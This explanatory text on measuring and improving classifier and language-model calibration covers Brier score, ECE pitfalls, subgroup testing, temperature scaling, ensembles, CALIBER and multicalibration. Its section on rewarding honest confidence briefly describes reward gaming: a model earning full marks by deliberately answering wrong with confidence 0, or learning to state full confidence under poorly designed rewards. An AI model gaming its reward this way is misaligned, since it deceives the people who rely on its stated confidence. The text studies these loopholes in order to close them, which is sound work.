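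The *Brier score* is the squared error already computed for the day and night photographs: the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0). A lower score is better. The classifier in the table scores 0.151, and the version that always reports 0.79 scores 0.166, so the Brier score favours the classifier with the larger ECE. It also splits into three parts that the table alone determines:

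Brier score = calibration loss − discrimination + uncertainty

0.1513 = 0.0035 − 0.0181 + 0.1659

The calibration loss is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the average squared distance of each group's accuracy from the overall accuracy, so it is large when the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.79 × 0.21 here. Perfect calibration would improve this classifier's Brier score by 0.0035, whereas perfect discrimination would improve it by almost 0.15. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence of calibration unless the researcher also reports the three terms separately.

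*Log loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true outcome. If the outcome is just whether the classifier's answer is right, a wrong answer has a log loss of 3.0 at confidence 0.95, 9.2 at confidence 0.9999, and infinity at confidence 1. The Brier score is at most 1 for each of them. A single error made with near certainty can therefore dominate the log loss of a whole test. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) limits this effect by treating every probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001.

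A classifier cannot improve its Brier score or log loss on average by misreporting its confidence. If an answer is right with probability 0.7, its expected Brier score at confidence c is (c − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest at c = 0.7. Expected log loss is also lowest at c = 0.7.

The Brier score also works for ambiguous inputs if the outcome is replaced by the correct probability distribution. Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026) did this for 703 questions in MMDM, a benchmark for decision models. In one example, a software tool succeeds 70% of the time, so the right answer is 0.7 for success and 0.3 for failure. A model that assigns success a probability of 1 has an error of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, while an even split has an error of 0.08. Of the 28 models they tested, WeMM-JEV 27B was the most accurate on questions with a single right answer, at 76.0%. On the 703 questions, its average error was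 0.233, worse than the 0.205 of a uniform guess, and more than half of the other models also did worse than guessing. Jev had the lowest error, 0.110, with an accuracy of 67.2%.

But Jev does not always split its probability when it should. Sharma and colleagues asked it to prioritize support tickets under a rule that depends partly on the customer's tier. They then deleted the tier, so two adjacent priorities fitted each ticket equally well. Jev still gave one of them an average probability of 0.89.

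### Where expected calibration error misleads

ECE depends on the choice of bins, because gaps in opposite directions cancel within a bin. For example, a classifier might give 500 answers with confidence 0.82, of which 92% are right, and 500 with confidence 0.88, of which 78% are right. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.85 gives an ECE of 0.10. Splitting bins can never lower the ECE. With one bin per answer, the classifier in the table would have an ECE of 0.27 instead of 0.045.

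Common binning schemes often give similar values of ECE. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) recalculated each model's ECE under other binning schemes, and no value changed by more than 0.005. But the top bin is too wide for accurate classifiers. With 15 equal-width bins, it runs from 0.933 to 1, so an operator whose threshold is 0.99 learns little from it.

A small sample makes the ECE too high. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will be right slightly more or less often than expected in each bin, and the absolute values in the formula prevent these chance gaps from cancelling. With 50 answers per bin and a confidence around 0.8, the average chance gap is about 0.045. A perfectly calibrated classifier would then have the same ECE as the overconfident one in the table. Halving the chance gap takes four times as many answers.

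Sharma and colleagues correct for this by estimating the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model. They keep the model's confidences, replace each outcome with a random one that is right with probability equal to the confidence, and compute the ECE. The average over 200 repetitions is the noise floor. For the classifier in the table, the floor is about 0.015, so its ECE is three times the floor. Chance alone rarely gives a ratio above about 1.5. With 500 items per question, the floor in their tests ranged from 0.002 to 0.049, depending on how spread out the probabilities were, so an ECE of 0.04 could be twenty times the floor on one question and below it on another.

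Expected calibration error (ECE) barely changes when a classifier is miscalibrated on a rare group of inputs, and this is the measure's most serious weakness for anyone worried about attackers. Suppose 2% of a classifier's inputs are photographs taken in fog, on which it has confidence 0.97 and accuracy 0.50. Half of its answers on these photographs are wrong, and they count as confident errors at any threshold up to 0.97. Yet the group adds at most 0.02 × 0.47, or about 0.009, to the ECE.

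Overconfidence on foggy photographs may add nothing to the ECE. Suppose they make up 2% of the inputs, and the classifier is right on half of them with confidence 0.97. If the other 98% of answers also have confidence 0.97 and are right 98% of the time, the overall accuracy is 0.9704 and the ECE is 0.0004. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest error in any bin, is equally small because the foggy photographs share a bin with all the others. Testing on more photographs would only make the estimate of 0.0004 more precise.

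### Testing more of the legitimate inputs

An operator can find such groups only by measuring calibration on each one separately. The easiest way to divide the inputs is by source, such as the dataset, the hospital or the kind of task. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on yes-or-no questions about misbehaviour by language models, such as whether a reply gave in to a user's mistaken belief. The ECE was 0.047 when all 31 benchmarks were pooled. Within a single benchmark the median ECE was 0.168, against a noise floor of 0.074, and on 24 of the 31 the ECE was higher than chance would plausibly produce. Pooling hid most of the error because Jev's probabilities were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others.

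Inputs can also be divided by language. Deußer and colleagues gave Jev a reading test in 122 language varieties and found an overall ECE of only 0.015. Jev's accuracy was 97.2% in English but only 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. They don't report an ECE for each language, and the overall figure cannot show whether Jev's confidence fell along with its accuracy. If Jev had answered the Fulfulde questions with an average confidence of 0.9, those answers would have added just 0.004 to the overall ECE.

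Testers can also damage the inputs in known ways. They can add blur, noise or compression to photographs at several levels of severity, and the right label stays the same as long as people can still recognise the picture. Sharma and colleagues did the equivalent with support tickets by changing the case of all letters, altering the spacing, introducing typing errors in 2% or 5% of letters, and replacing some letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. Putting the text in capitals, which people can read without difficulty, did the most damage. It lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points for Jev and by 30.5 points for one version of Laya, a small open model. A full test of calibration would also record whether confidence fell by the same amount.

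Another test for decision models is to reword the question, because the developer writes a new one for each task. Sharma and colleagues stated their priority rule in six ways that meant the same thing. Jev's accuracy on 500 tickets ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% depending on the wording, and wordings written to mislead lowered it further. If Jev's average confidence were the same under all six wordings, it would differ from accuracy by at least 11.9 points under at least one of them. An operator should measure calibration with the exact wording that the software will use.

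Calibration should also be measured on the answers that the software will act on. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su et al., 2026) describes a model that checks whether other models' responses are correct. When it scored responses one at a time, 92% of those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct. When the software generated 32 candidates and kept the one with the highest score, only 78% of the kept responses in that range were correct. Picking the highest score favours responses that the checker has overrated.

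### How many answers a test needs

An operator might want to claim that at most 1% of a classifier's confident answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So an operator who sees no errors in about 300 confident answers can make the claim with 95% assurance. If one answer is wrong, the same claim takes about 475 answers. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no errors.

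Only answers that reach the threshold count towards these totals. If 40% of answers reach it, getting 300 that count takes about 750 labelled inputs. If a group such as the foggy photographs makes up 2% of the traffic, a random sample would need about 37,500 inputs to include 750 from that group. Collecting the group's inputs deliberately takes much less work.

If a classifier's accuracy is 0.9, estimating it to within 3 percentage points takes about 380 answers, and estimating it to within 1 point takes about 3,500.

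The number of answers needed grows quickly with the number of groups. To be 95% sure that the 1% bound holds for 20 groups at once, an operator needs about 600 error-free confident answers from each group, or 12,000 in all. Crossing those groups with 30 kinds and levels of damage and six wordings gives 3,600 combinations. At 300 answers each, testing them all would take more than a million answers. Damaged copies can reuse the original labels, so most of the work is running the classifier. Still, testers usually vary one thing at a time, as Sharma and colleagues did, and can miss failures that occur only when two things change together.

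All these numbers assume random draws from each group, whereas an attacker chooses what to send. (Worst-case calibration error, a separate measure, takes the largest error that an attacker can force.)

### Decision models in 2026

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compares 17 fast systems on identical inputs. Each input describes a situation in which a software agent must choose its next step, for example in a household text game or a customer-service case, and lists every permitted action. What the agent has seen so far determines which actions are right. Most of the systems were decision models, and three were ordinary language models whose probabilities Li and colleagues read out directly.

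Excluding two of the weakest systems, ECE ranged from 0.026 for Cygnet, whose design includes a calibration step, to 0.266 for Vega-27B. Jev's ECE was 0.068. Accuracy was a poor predictor of calibration. Gemma-4-31B, one of the ordinary language models, chose the right action more often than any other fast system, but its ECE was 0.191.

Comparing average confidence with accuracy gives the direction of the error:

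| System | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.191 |
| Torchcast-27B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.072 |
| Vega-27B | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.266 |

Gemma's confidence is almost always close to 1. Its average is 0.98, so at most about a fifth of its answers can fall below a threshold of 0.9, and a person would review few of them even though 21% are wrong. Vega is underconfident and would send many correct answers for review. For both systems, the ECE is almost equal to the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so nearly all the gaps between confidence and accuracy must have the same sign. Torchcast's average confidence and accuracy differ by only 0.01, but its ECE is 0.072, so it is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

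Several groups have measured Jev's calibration, and their results differ by a factor of six. Besides the studies already described, *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested it on 15 labelling tasks, and Zhuang and colleagues, who develop a competing model, tested it on 7,800 questions that mostly require calculation or careful checking.

| Study | Questions | Summary | Jev's ECE |
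|---|---|---|---|
| Deußer and colleagues | 22 public multiple-choice datasets | Pooled | 0.028 |
| Guo, Deng and colleagues | 31 yes-or-no benchmarks | Pooled | 0.047 |
| Li and colleagues | Next actions of software agents | Pooled | 0.068 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Calculation and checking | Pooled | 0.138 |
| *Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* | 15 labelling tasks | Median task | 0.157 |
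| Guo, Deng and colleagues | 31 yes-or-no benchmarks | Median benchmark | 0.168 |

Part of the spread comes from pooling, as the two figures from Guo, Deng and colleagues show. Pooling also gives large datasets more weight. Three datasets supplied 63% of the answers behind the figure of 0.028, and the unweighted average over the 22 datasets was 0.061.

Much of the rest comes from how hard the questions are. Deußer and colleagues found Jev's ECE highest on the datasets where its accuracy was lowest. Its ECE was 0.003 on identifying languages, with 99.6% accuracy, and 0.279 on naming the emotion in a message, with 58.5% accuracy. Difficulty can also change whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Cloudflare's decision model Clef was underconfident in the tests by Li and colleagues, with an average confidence of 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.76. It was overconfident on the questions chosen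 by Zhuang and colleagues, with an ECE of 0.193. Clef's confidence probably did not fall enough when the questions became harder.

Label quality also affects measured calibration. The emotion labels come from hashtags and are often wrong, and a wrong label makes a right answer count as an error. Some of Jev's apparent overconfidence on that dataset may therefore come from wrong labels. Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem by computing their labels from a stated rule, and they found Jev underconfident on every question about tickets and phishing emails. Deußer and colleagues had found the same version overconfident on 20 of 22 datasets. The two results are compatible because Jev was right every time on several of the generated questions, and a classifier that is always right cannot be overconfident. When people supply the labels, calibration is measured against their judgement. *Beyond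 Ranking* (2026) compared the probabilities of Jev and several other models with assessors' judgements of whether a document was relevant to a search, and found none of the models calibrated.

Studies of yes-or-no questions may also differ in which probability they measure. Deußer and colleagues compare the probability of "yes" with how often "yes" is the right answer, and call Jev slightly underconfident because that probability is too low on average. But Jev can then be overconfident when it answers "no". If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 when "yes" is right 30% of the time, it answers "no" with confidence 0.8 but is right only 70% of the time. When Deußer and colleagues asked about many labels at once, most of them rare, the probability of "yes" was too high. It averaged 0.209, while "yes" was right in 4.1% of cases.

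Small differences in ECE between studies may be noise. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports that Jev's ECE varied by up to 0.012 from one run to the next on the same questions.

How much harm a calibration error does depends on the decision. Sharma and colleagues considered a phishing filter for which missing an attack is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Such a filter should flag any email with a probability of phishing above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev classified 98.4% of the emails correctly when it gave the more likely answer. But it was underconfident and gave nearly every legitimate email a probability of phishing above 4.8%. A filter using those probabilities flagged 498 of the 500 emails, about half of which were legitimate.

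## How calibration is improved, and how much survives a change of inputs

Developers improve calibration by correcting the confidence of a trained classifier, by changing how they train it, or by averaging several classifiers. All these methods use a sample of labelled inputs, and most work well on new inputs from the same distribution. Good calibration is harder to maintain on inputs unlike the sample. Operators meet such inputs whenever customers, cameras or products change, and an attacker can supply them on purpose.

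### Correcting a finished classifier

*Temperature scaling* divides every score by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The shop's scores of 3, 1 and 0 gave "refund" a confidence of 0.84. With T = 2 the scores become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.63.

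To find T, a developer runs the classifier on a *calibration set* of labelled inputs not used in training and picks the temperature that minimizes the average log loss. Suppose a classifier with two labels always scores its preferred label 3 higher than the other. Its confidence is always 0.95, but only 800 of its 1,000 answers on the calibration set are right. The average log loss is lowest when the confidence is 0.8, which requires a score gap of ln 4, or 1.39, so T = 3/1.39 = 2.16. This lowers the average log loss from 0.65 to 0.50.

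Real score gaps vary from input to input, so a computer has to search for T. Guo and colleagues' search took about ten steps and a fraction of a second. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the average loss is a convex function of 1/T, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. There is one best temperature as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on the calibration set. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the corrected confidence approaches 1. A calibration set too small to contain a mistake can therefore make overconfidence worse. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

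Temperature scaling never changes which answer the classifier gives, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that any other fixed linear transformation of the scores changes the answer for some inputs, unless it differs from temperature scaling only in ways that softmax cancels out.

A single temperature also moves every confidence in the same direction, so it cannot correct two groups whose errors point in opposite directions. The day and night photographs described earlier all had confidence 0.8, but the classifier was right on 95% of the day ones and 65% of the night ones. With two labels, the day photographs need a temperature of 0.47 and the night ones 2.24. On an equal mixture the best single temperature is exactly 1, because 80% of all the answers are right, so both errors of 15 points remain. A developer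 could fit one temperature for each group, but only after noticing that the groups differ. (*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes the ordinary method as one for calibration within a single domain.)

*Platt scaling* is an older method for yes-or-no classifiers with a single score z. It fits two numbers, a and b, and reports

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

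The number a multiplies the scores, as 1/T does, and b shifts them all up or down. The shift matters when "yes" is rare. Suppose a classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on inputs where "yes" is correct only 10% of the time. Changing the temperature doesn't help, because a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of zero, which stays zero at any temperature. Setting b to −2.2 lowers the probability to 0.1. It also changes the answer from "yes" to "no", which improves accuracy on these inputs.

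*Histogram binning* sorts the calibration set into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. For the classifier with 1,000 photographs in the previous section, 0.95 would become 0.92 and 0.80 would become 0.70. *Isotonic regression* chooses the bins and their values together to minimise squared error, without ever giving a higher original confidence a lower corrected one. If three neighbouring bins of equal size had accuracies of 0.60, 0.72 and 0.68, it would merge the last two and give both 0.70. Both methods can lower some confidences and raise others, but the day and night photographs all start at 0.8, so they still get the same value.

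Guo and colleagues compared these methods on image and text classifiers in 2017. Their image datasets included CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of 100 kinds of object, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds.

| Inputs and network | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| 200 species of bird, ResNet-50 | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
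| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| Film reviews, good or bad, TreeLSTM | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.017 |

More flexible corrections did no better. *Matrix scaling* lets each corrected score depend on all the original scores, which requires 10,100 parameters for 100 labels. Fitted on 5,000 images, it raised the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 to 0.255. In all these experiments, the calibration and test sets came from the same distribution, which is the most favourable case for any correction.

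### Changing the training

The same experiments made it widely known that accurate networks can be badly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a small network with a 1998 design, had an ECE of 0.049, while the much deeper and more accurate ResNet-110 had an ECE of 0.165. Greater depth, greater width and weaker penalties on large parameters were all associated with higher ECE, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these factors caused it.

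Developers train most classifiers with log loss, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Training can still make a large network overconfident, because the loss is computed only on the training examples. Once the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, training can lower the loss further only by raising the network's confidence. Guo and colleagues observed this late in the training of one network, when its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% but its log loss on them got worse. Temperature scaling uses the same loss but is much less prone to this problem, because it fits only one number and uses examples that the network wasn't trained on.

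*Label smoothing* removes the incentive for extreme confidence. Instead of a target of 1 for the right label and 0 for the rest, the developer chooses a small number α and sets

target for label k = (1 − α) × (1 if k is right, otherwise 0) + α/K

With ten labels and α = 0.1, label smoothing gives the right label a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the right label's score is ln 91, or about 4.5, above the others, whereas with ordinary targets a larger gap always lowers the loss. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing could reduce ECE about as well as temperature scaling.

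Label smoothing works by offsetting one bias with another. If the right label has a true probability of 0.99, the expected loss is lowest at 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.901, so a network that did not overfit would become underconfident. The usual version also smooths every training example by the same amount. (Some researchers smooth more on examples that are easy to attack.)

In *mixup*, the developer trains the network on blends of two examples. For a random λ between 0 and 1, the blended input and its target are

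x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

In mixup training, a picture made of 70% panda and 30% gibbon has a target of 0.7 for "panda" and 0.3 for "gibbon", so the network is trained on many inputs for which high confidence is wrong. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found in *On Mixup Training* that this improved calibration, and that blending the images but not the labels did not bring the same benefit. The network was also less prone to confident answers on random noise. However, a blend of two clear photographs does not much resemble a foggy one, so there is no general reason to expect the network's confidence to be right on foggy photographs.

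### Averaging several networks

An *ensemble* is a group of networks, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points, whose probabilities the developer averages. Suppose three networks give the unclear digit probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.45 of being a 7. The ensemble gives it the average, 0.78. On an ordinary 7, all three would be near 0.99, and so would the average. Averaging therefore lowers confidence mainly on inputs where the networks disagree, which a single temperature cannot do.

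Averaging also improves the squared error, by an amount that depends on the disagreement:

average squared error of the members = squared error of the ensemble + variance among the members

If the digit is a 7, this is 0.104 = 0.048 + 0.056. But an ensemble of calibrated networks is usually underconfident, because its confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members, while its answers are usually right more often than theirs. Developers can correct this with a temperature below 1. More seriously, networks trained on the same data may all rely on the same misleading cue, such as the marks on X-rays. They then give the same wrong answer, and averaging doesn't lower the confidence.

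### Damaged photographs

The best-known test of these methods on changed inputs is by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained classifiers on clean images and tested them on images with blur, noise and other damage at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the damage increased. Temperature scaling worked well on clean or slightly damaged images but did much worse than ensembles on severely damaged ones. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks were often enough.

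The two-label classifier with a temperature of 2.16 shows why temperature scaling fails here. Suppose blur lowers its accuracy from 80% to 60% but leaves the score gap at 3. The corrected confidence is still 0.8, which is now 20 points too high. The right temperature for blurred images would be 7.4, but computing it requires labelled blurred images. If the score gap shrinks as the images get worse, the confidence falls too, but it would fall at the same rate as the accuracy only by chance.

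Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image classifiers, especially those without the convolutions used in ResNet, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. Their calibration also decayed less on changed inputs, although it still decayed. Larger networks within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated on unfamiliar ones. The 2017 finding that gains in accuracy came with worse calibration therefore describes one generation of networks.

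### Language models before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model, using log loss, to predict the next *token* (a word or part of one) in a large body of text. They then *post-train* it to follow instructions and solve problems, often by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration before and after post-training. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the responses by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Their tests covered mathematics, trivia and hard factual questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families.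 Nearly all the models without post-training, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

Their explanation is that a poorly calibrated model could easily lower its log loss. If it is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, for example, it could do so by making every wording of its favoured answer a little less likely. Training should produce this improvement, provided the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. The explanation covers only questions like those in the training text.

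Many post-trained models were overconfident. For a version of Mistral-7B, imitating good responses under log loss harmed calibration little, but further training on which of two responses was preferred harmed it a lot. Rewarding correct answers has a similar effect. Suppose a model gives answer A in 70% of its responses and answer B in the other 30%, and A has a 70% chance of being right and B a 30% chance. The model is calibrated, and 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of its responses are right. It would earn more reward by always answering A, but its confidence would then be 1 and its accuracy only 70%.

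Step-by-step reasoning can instead make a model underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in school mathematics when they had models without post-training reason before answering. The most common answer was nearly always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the responses. A model that has to work out an answer can't predict that answer at the start, so the explanation for good calibration no longer applies.

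### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward depends on the stated confidence in the right way, but many rewards don't work. For example, suppose a model receives c for a right answer given with confidence c and loses c for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability π, the expected reward is (2π − 1)c. Whenever π is above one half, this is highest at c = 1, so the model learns to state full confidence.

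The Brier score and log loss avoid this problem, since misreporting the confidence never improves them on average. Statisticians call such scores *proper scoring rules*, and a developer can turn them into rewards by reversing their signs. Zhuang and colleagues give a general form for such rules. As the confidence c rises, the expected reward changes at the rate

w(c) × (π − c)

where w is any positive weight. The reward rises while c is below π and falls once c is above it, so the best choice is c = π whatever the weight. The weight determines which mistakes matter most. In training their StartLux-Decision models, Zhuang and colleagues used a weight about 3.5 times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5, because software often acts on answers with confidence near 0.9.

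Under the Brier score, a model rewarded only for calibration can earn full marks by deliberately giving a wrong answer with confidence 0. Adding one point for a right answer closes this loophole. If the model honestly reports its probability π of being right, its expected total is then 1 + π², which is highest when the answer is certain to be right.

### CALIBER: trained on mathematics, tested elsewhere

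*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) used rewards of this kind to train two language models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems. Each model states one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The reward compares the first with the share of right answers among several attempts at the same problem, and the second with whether this particular answer is right. Finlay and colleagues then tested the second confidence on new mathematics problems and on three kinds of question not covered in the calibration training: graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). The table gives the larger model's ECE.

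| Test questions | Accuracy with CALIBER | ECE before | ECE with a reward for right answers only | ECE with CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.82 | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.58 | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.05 | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

Rewarding only right answers raised the ECE on all four tests, for the smaller model as well. The four values are what one would expect from a model that states a confidence of about 0.99 on every question. CALIBER reduced the ECE in every case and lowered accuracy in mathematics by less than two points. The smaller model's ECE was 0.028 in mathematics, 0.093 on GPQA, 0.082 on TriviaQA and 0.296 on SimpleQA.

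Some of the improvement therefore carries over to unfamiliar questions, but the amount varies widely. Finlay and colleagues used only 198 of the GPQA questions, so chance alone could move the accuracy by three or four points, and the value of 0.025 is less precise than it looks. On SimpleQA the larger model was right 5% of the time. If its errors in confidence were nearly all overconfidence, as is likely at that accuracy, its average confidence was about 0.45. That is far better than 0.99, and rejecting answers with confidence below 0.9 would probably remove many of the wrong ones, but the stated probabilities are still badly wrong.

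Good calibration on familiar questions did not predict which training method would do well on other kinds. Finlay and colleagues also trained a version of the larger model that stated its confidence only before reasoning. In mathematics its ECE was 0.023, almost equal to CALIBER's. But its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its ECE was 0.190 on GPQA, 0.183 on TriviaQA and 0.756 on SimpleQA. A constant confidence of about 0.80 would produce all four ECEs. The model had apparently learned roughly how often it solves mathematics problems and reported that rate for all questions.

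When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets of the two confidences in the smaller model, the ECE in mathematics was 0.024, slightly better than CALIBER's 0.028, but the ECE on SimpleQA was 0.529, compared with CALIBER's 0.296. A developer who had tested only on mathematics would have chosen the method that was worse on unfamiliar questions.

### StartLux-Decision: familiar and generated questions

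Zhuang and colleagues combined several of these methods in their decision models. They first trained the models with log loss and fitted a separate temperature for each type of question. All the initial temperatures were above 1, so the models had been overconfident. They then used reinforcement learning to train some models to reason when their first confidence was below 0.9. The reward was how much reasoning improved a proper score, minus a penalty for very long reasoning.

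On held-out questions of the kinds used in training, the reinforcement learning improved calibration only slightly. It lowered the ECE after reasoning from 0.090 to 0.081 for the smallest reasoning model, which has 4 billion parameters. Temperature scaling brought the ECE down to about 0.03 with or without the reinforcement learning. The larger models' calibration changed by no more than chance would explain. The main benefit of the reinforcement learning was that reasoning became shorter and finished more often.

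For a test on other inputs, Zhuang and colleagues used DecisionPivot, the same 7,800 generated questions on which they tested Jev, about matters such as schedules, ledgers and company policies. They had not used it to choose any model or setting. (The training data did include generated questions about procedures, made from different templates, so the inputs were new without being wholly unfamiliar.)

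| Reasoning model | ECE on held-out questions of familiar kinds | ECE on DecisionPivot |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| 9 billion parameters | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.016 | 0.052 |

The models' calibration ranking reversed on DecisionPivot. The largest model, which was the best calibrated on familiar questions, was the worst calibrated there and was underconfident on average. For an operator, underconfidence mostly means unnecessary reviews, which are less harmful than confident errors.

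Picking the best of 32 responses made these models overconfident, as the previous section described. Zhuang and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the confidence on already selected answers, with information about the competing responses as an extra input. Average confidence then came within 2.7 points of accuracy over 184 combinations of models, tasks and selection rules. On datasets not used to fit the correction, confidence still exceeded accuracy by up to 6.1 points.

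### Multicalibration and the new mix of inputs

Unlike the methods described so far, multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a collection, comes with a guarantee for some changes of inputs. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) studies a version of the repair algorithm that can start from any finished predictor. At each step, the algorithm uses a simple learner, such as a small decision tree, to find a pattern in the remaining errors, then corrects the predictions along that pattern. It stops when the strongest pattern found is weaker than a tolerance.

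Their guarantee applies when the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input does not. More fog on the road is a change of this kind. A new refund policy is not, because the same message then has a different right answer. Write w(x) for how many times more common input x is in the new mix than in the old one. Then

average error on the new inputs = average of w(x) × error over the old inputs

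If w is one of the patterns that the algorithm has checked, the right-hand side is small, so the average error on the new inputs is small too. This requires no labels from the new mix and no advance knowledge of what it will be. When w is only close to a checked pattern, the bound grows with the distance between them. For calibration to carry over at each level of confidence, and not only on average, the algorithm must also check the patterns within each range of predictions.

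The guarantee is weakest for rare inputs. If the new mix consists entirely of a group that made up a fraction q of the old one, the bound on its average error is α/q, where α is the tolerance on the old inputs. The foggy photographs in the previous section were 2% of the total. To guarantee an average error of at most 5 points when all the new inputs are foggy, α must be at most 0.001. For brown pandas, which were one photograph in a million, α must be at most 0.00000005. If the old mix contained no inputs of the new kind, w is infinite for them and the bound provides no guarantee.

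In Ye and Li's simulations, which had a numerical outcome and four demographic groups, correcting many small groups improved calibration but could slightly raise the overall error, because the algorithm began to fit noise. Stopping early limited this overfitting, and with more data the algorithm could safely run for longer. A flexible predictor was often more accurate overall than a simple linear one but had larger errors within some groups. Without separate corrections for each group, adding a constant to the predictions in each range helped little, whereas decision trees and linear corrections that used the inputs' features helped much more.

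Multicalibration has done well in practice on moderate changes of inputs. Ye and Li cite earlier studies, including work on health surveys, in which multicalibrated predictors matched or beat the standard method of reweighting the old data to resemble each new population. Those populations contained known kinds of people in different proportions. A new camera, an unfamiliar dialect or a deliberately altered message can produce inputs that have no counterpart in the old data to reweight.

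## Why classifiers are overconfident on unusual inputs

Training adjusts a classifier's answers on the training examples but does not directly limit its confidence on other inputs. Its confidence on unusual inputs therefore depends on how its formula happens to extend beyond the training data, and in many networks that confidence approaches certainty.

### Three reasons for doubt

A classifier may have reason to be unsure when an input is ambiguous, legitimate but unlike the training data, or out of scope. The unclear digit is ambiguous: 60 of 100 readers take it for a 7, so the classifier should put 0.6 on 7 no matter how many digits it was trained on. The brown panda is unlike the training data but has a definite right answer, and training on a few hundred labelled photographs of brown pandas would justify much higher confidence. A job application sent to the shop by mistake is out of scope,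 so every label is wrong and the classifier should abstain.

Dietterich gives a similar list of threats to a classifier's competence in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*. He adds regions where the training labels are unreliable, and points out that traditional classifiers return a prediction in all these cases. An operator cannot tell from confidence alone which case applies, since a value of 0.6 may come from any of them.

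*Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the answer itself, which remains however much the classifier learns. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.5. The predictor may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell whether the coin is biased towards heads or towards tails.

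Researchers often try to separate the two by comparing several networks trained on the same data. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*,

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

which is 0 bits when one label has all the probability and 1 bit for an even split between two labels. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the standard decomposition:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + mutual information

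The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy represents the aleatoric part, and the *mutual information* represents the epistemic part, which is large when the networks disagree. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) describes the mutual information as how much one would learn about the network's parameters from the input's label.

Here are two networks' probabilities for three inputs, each with two possible labels:

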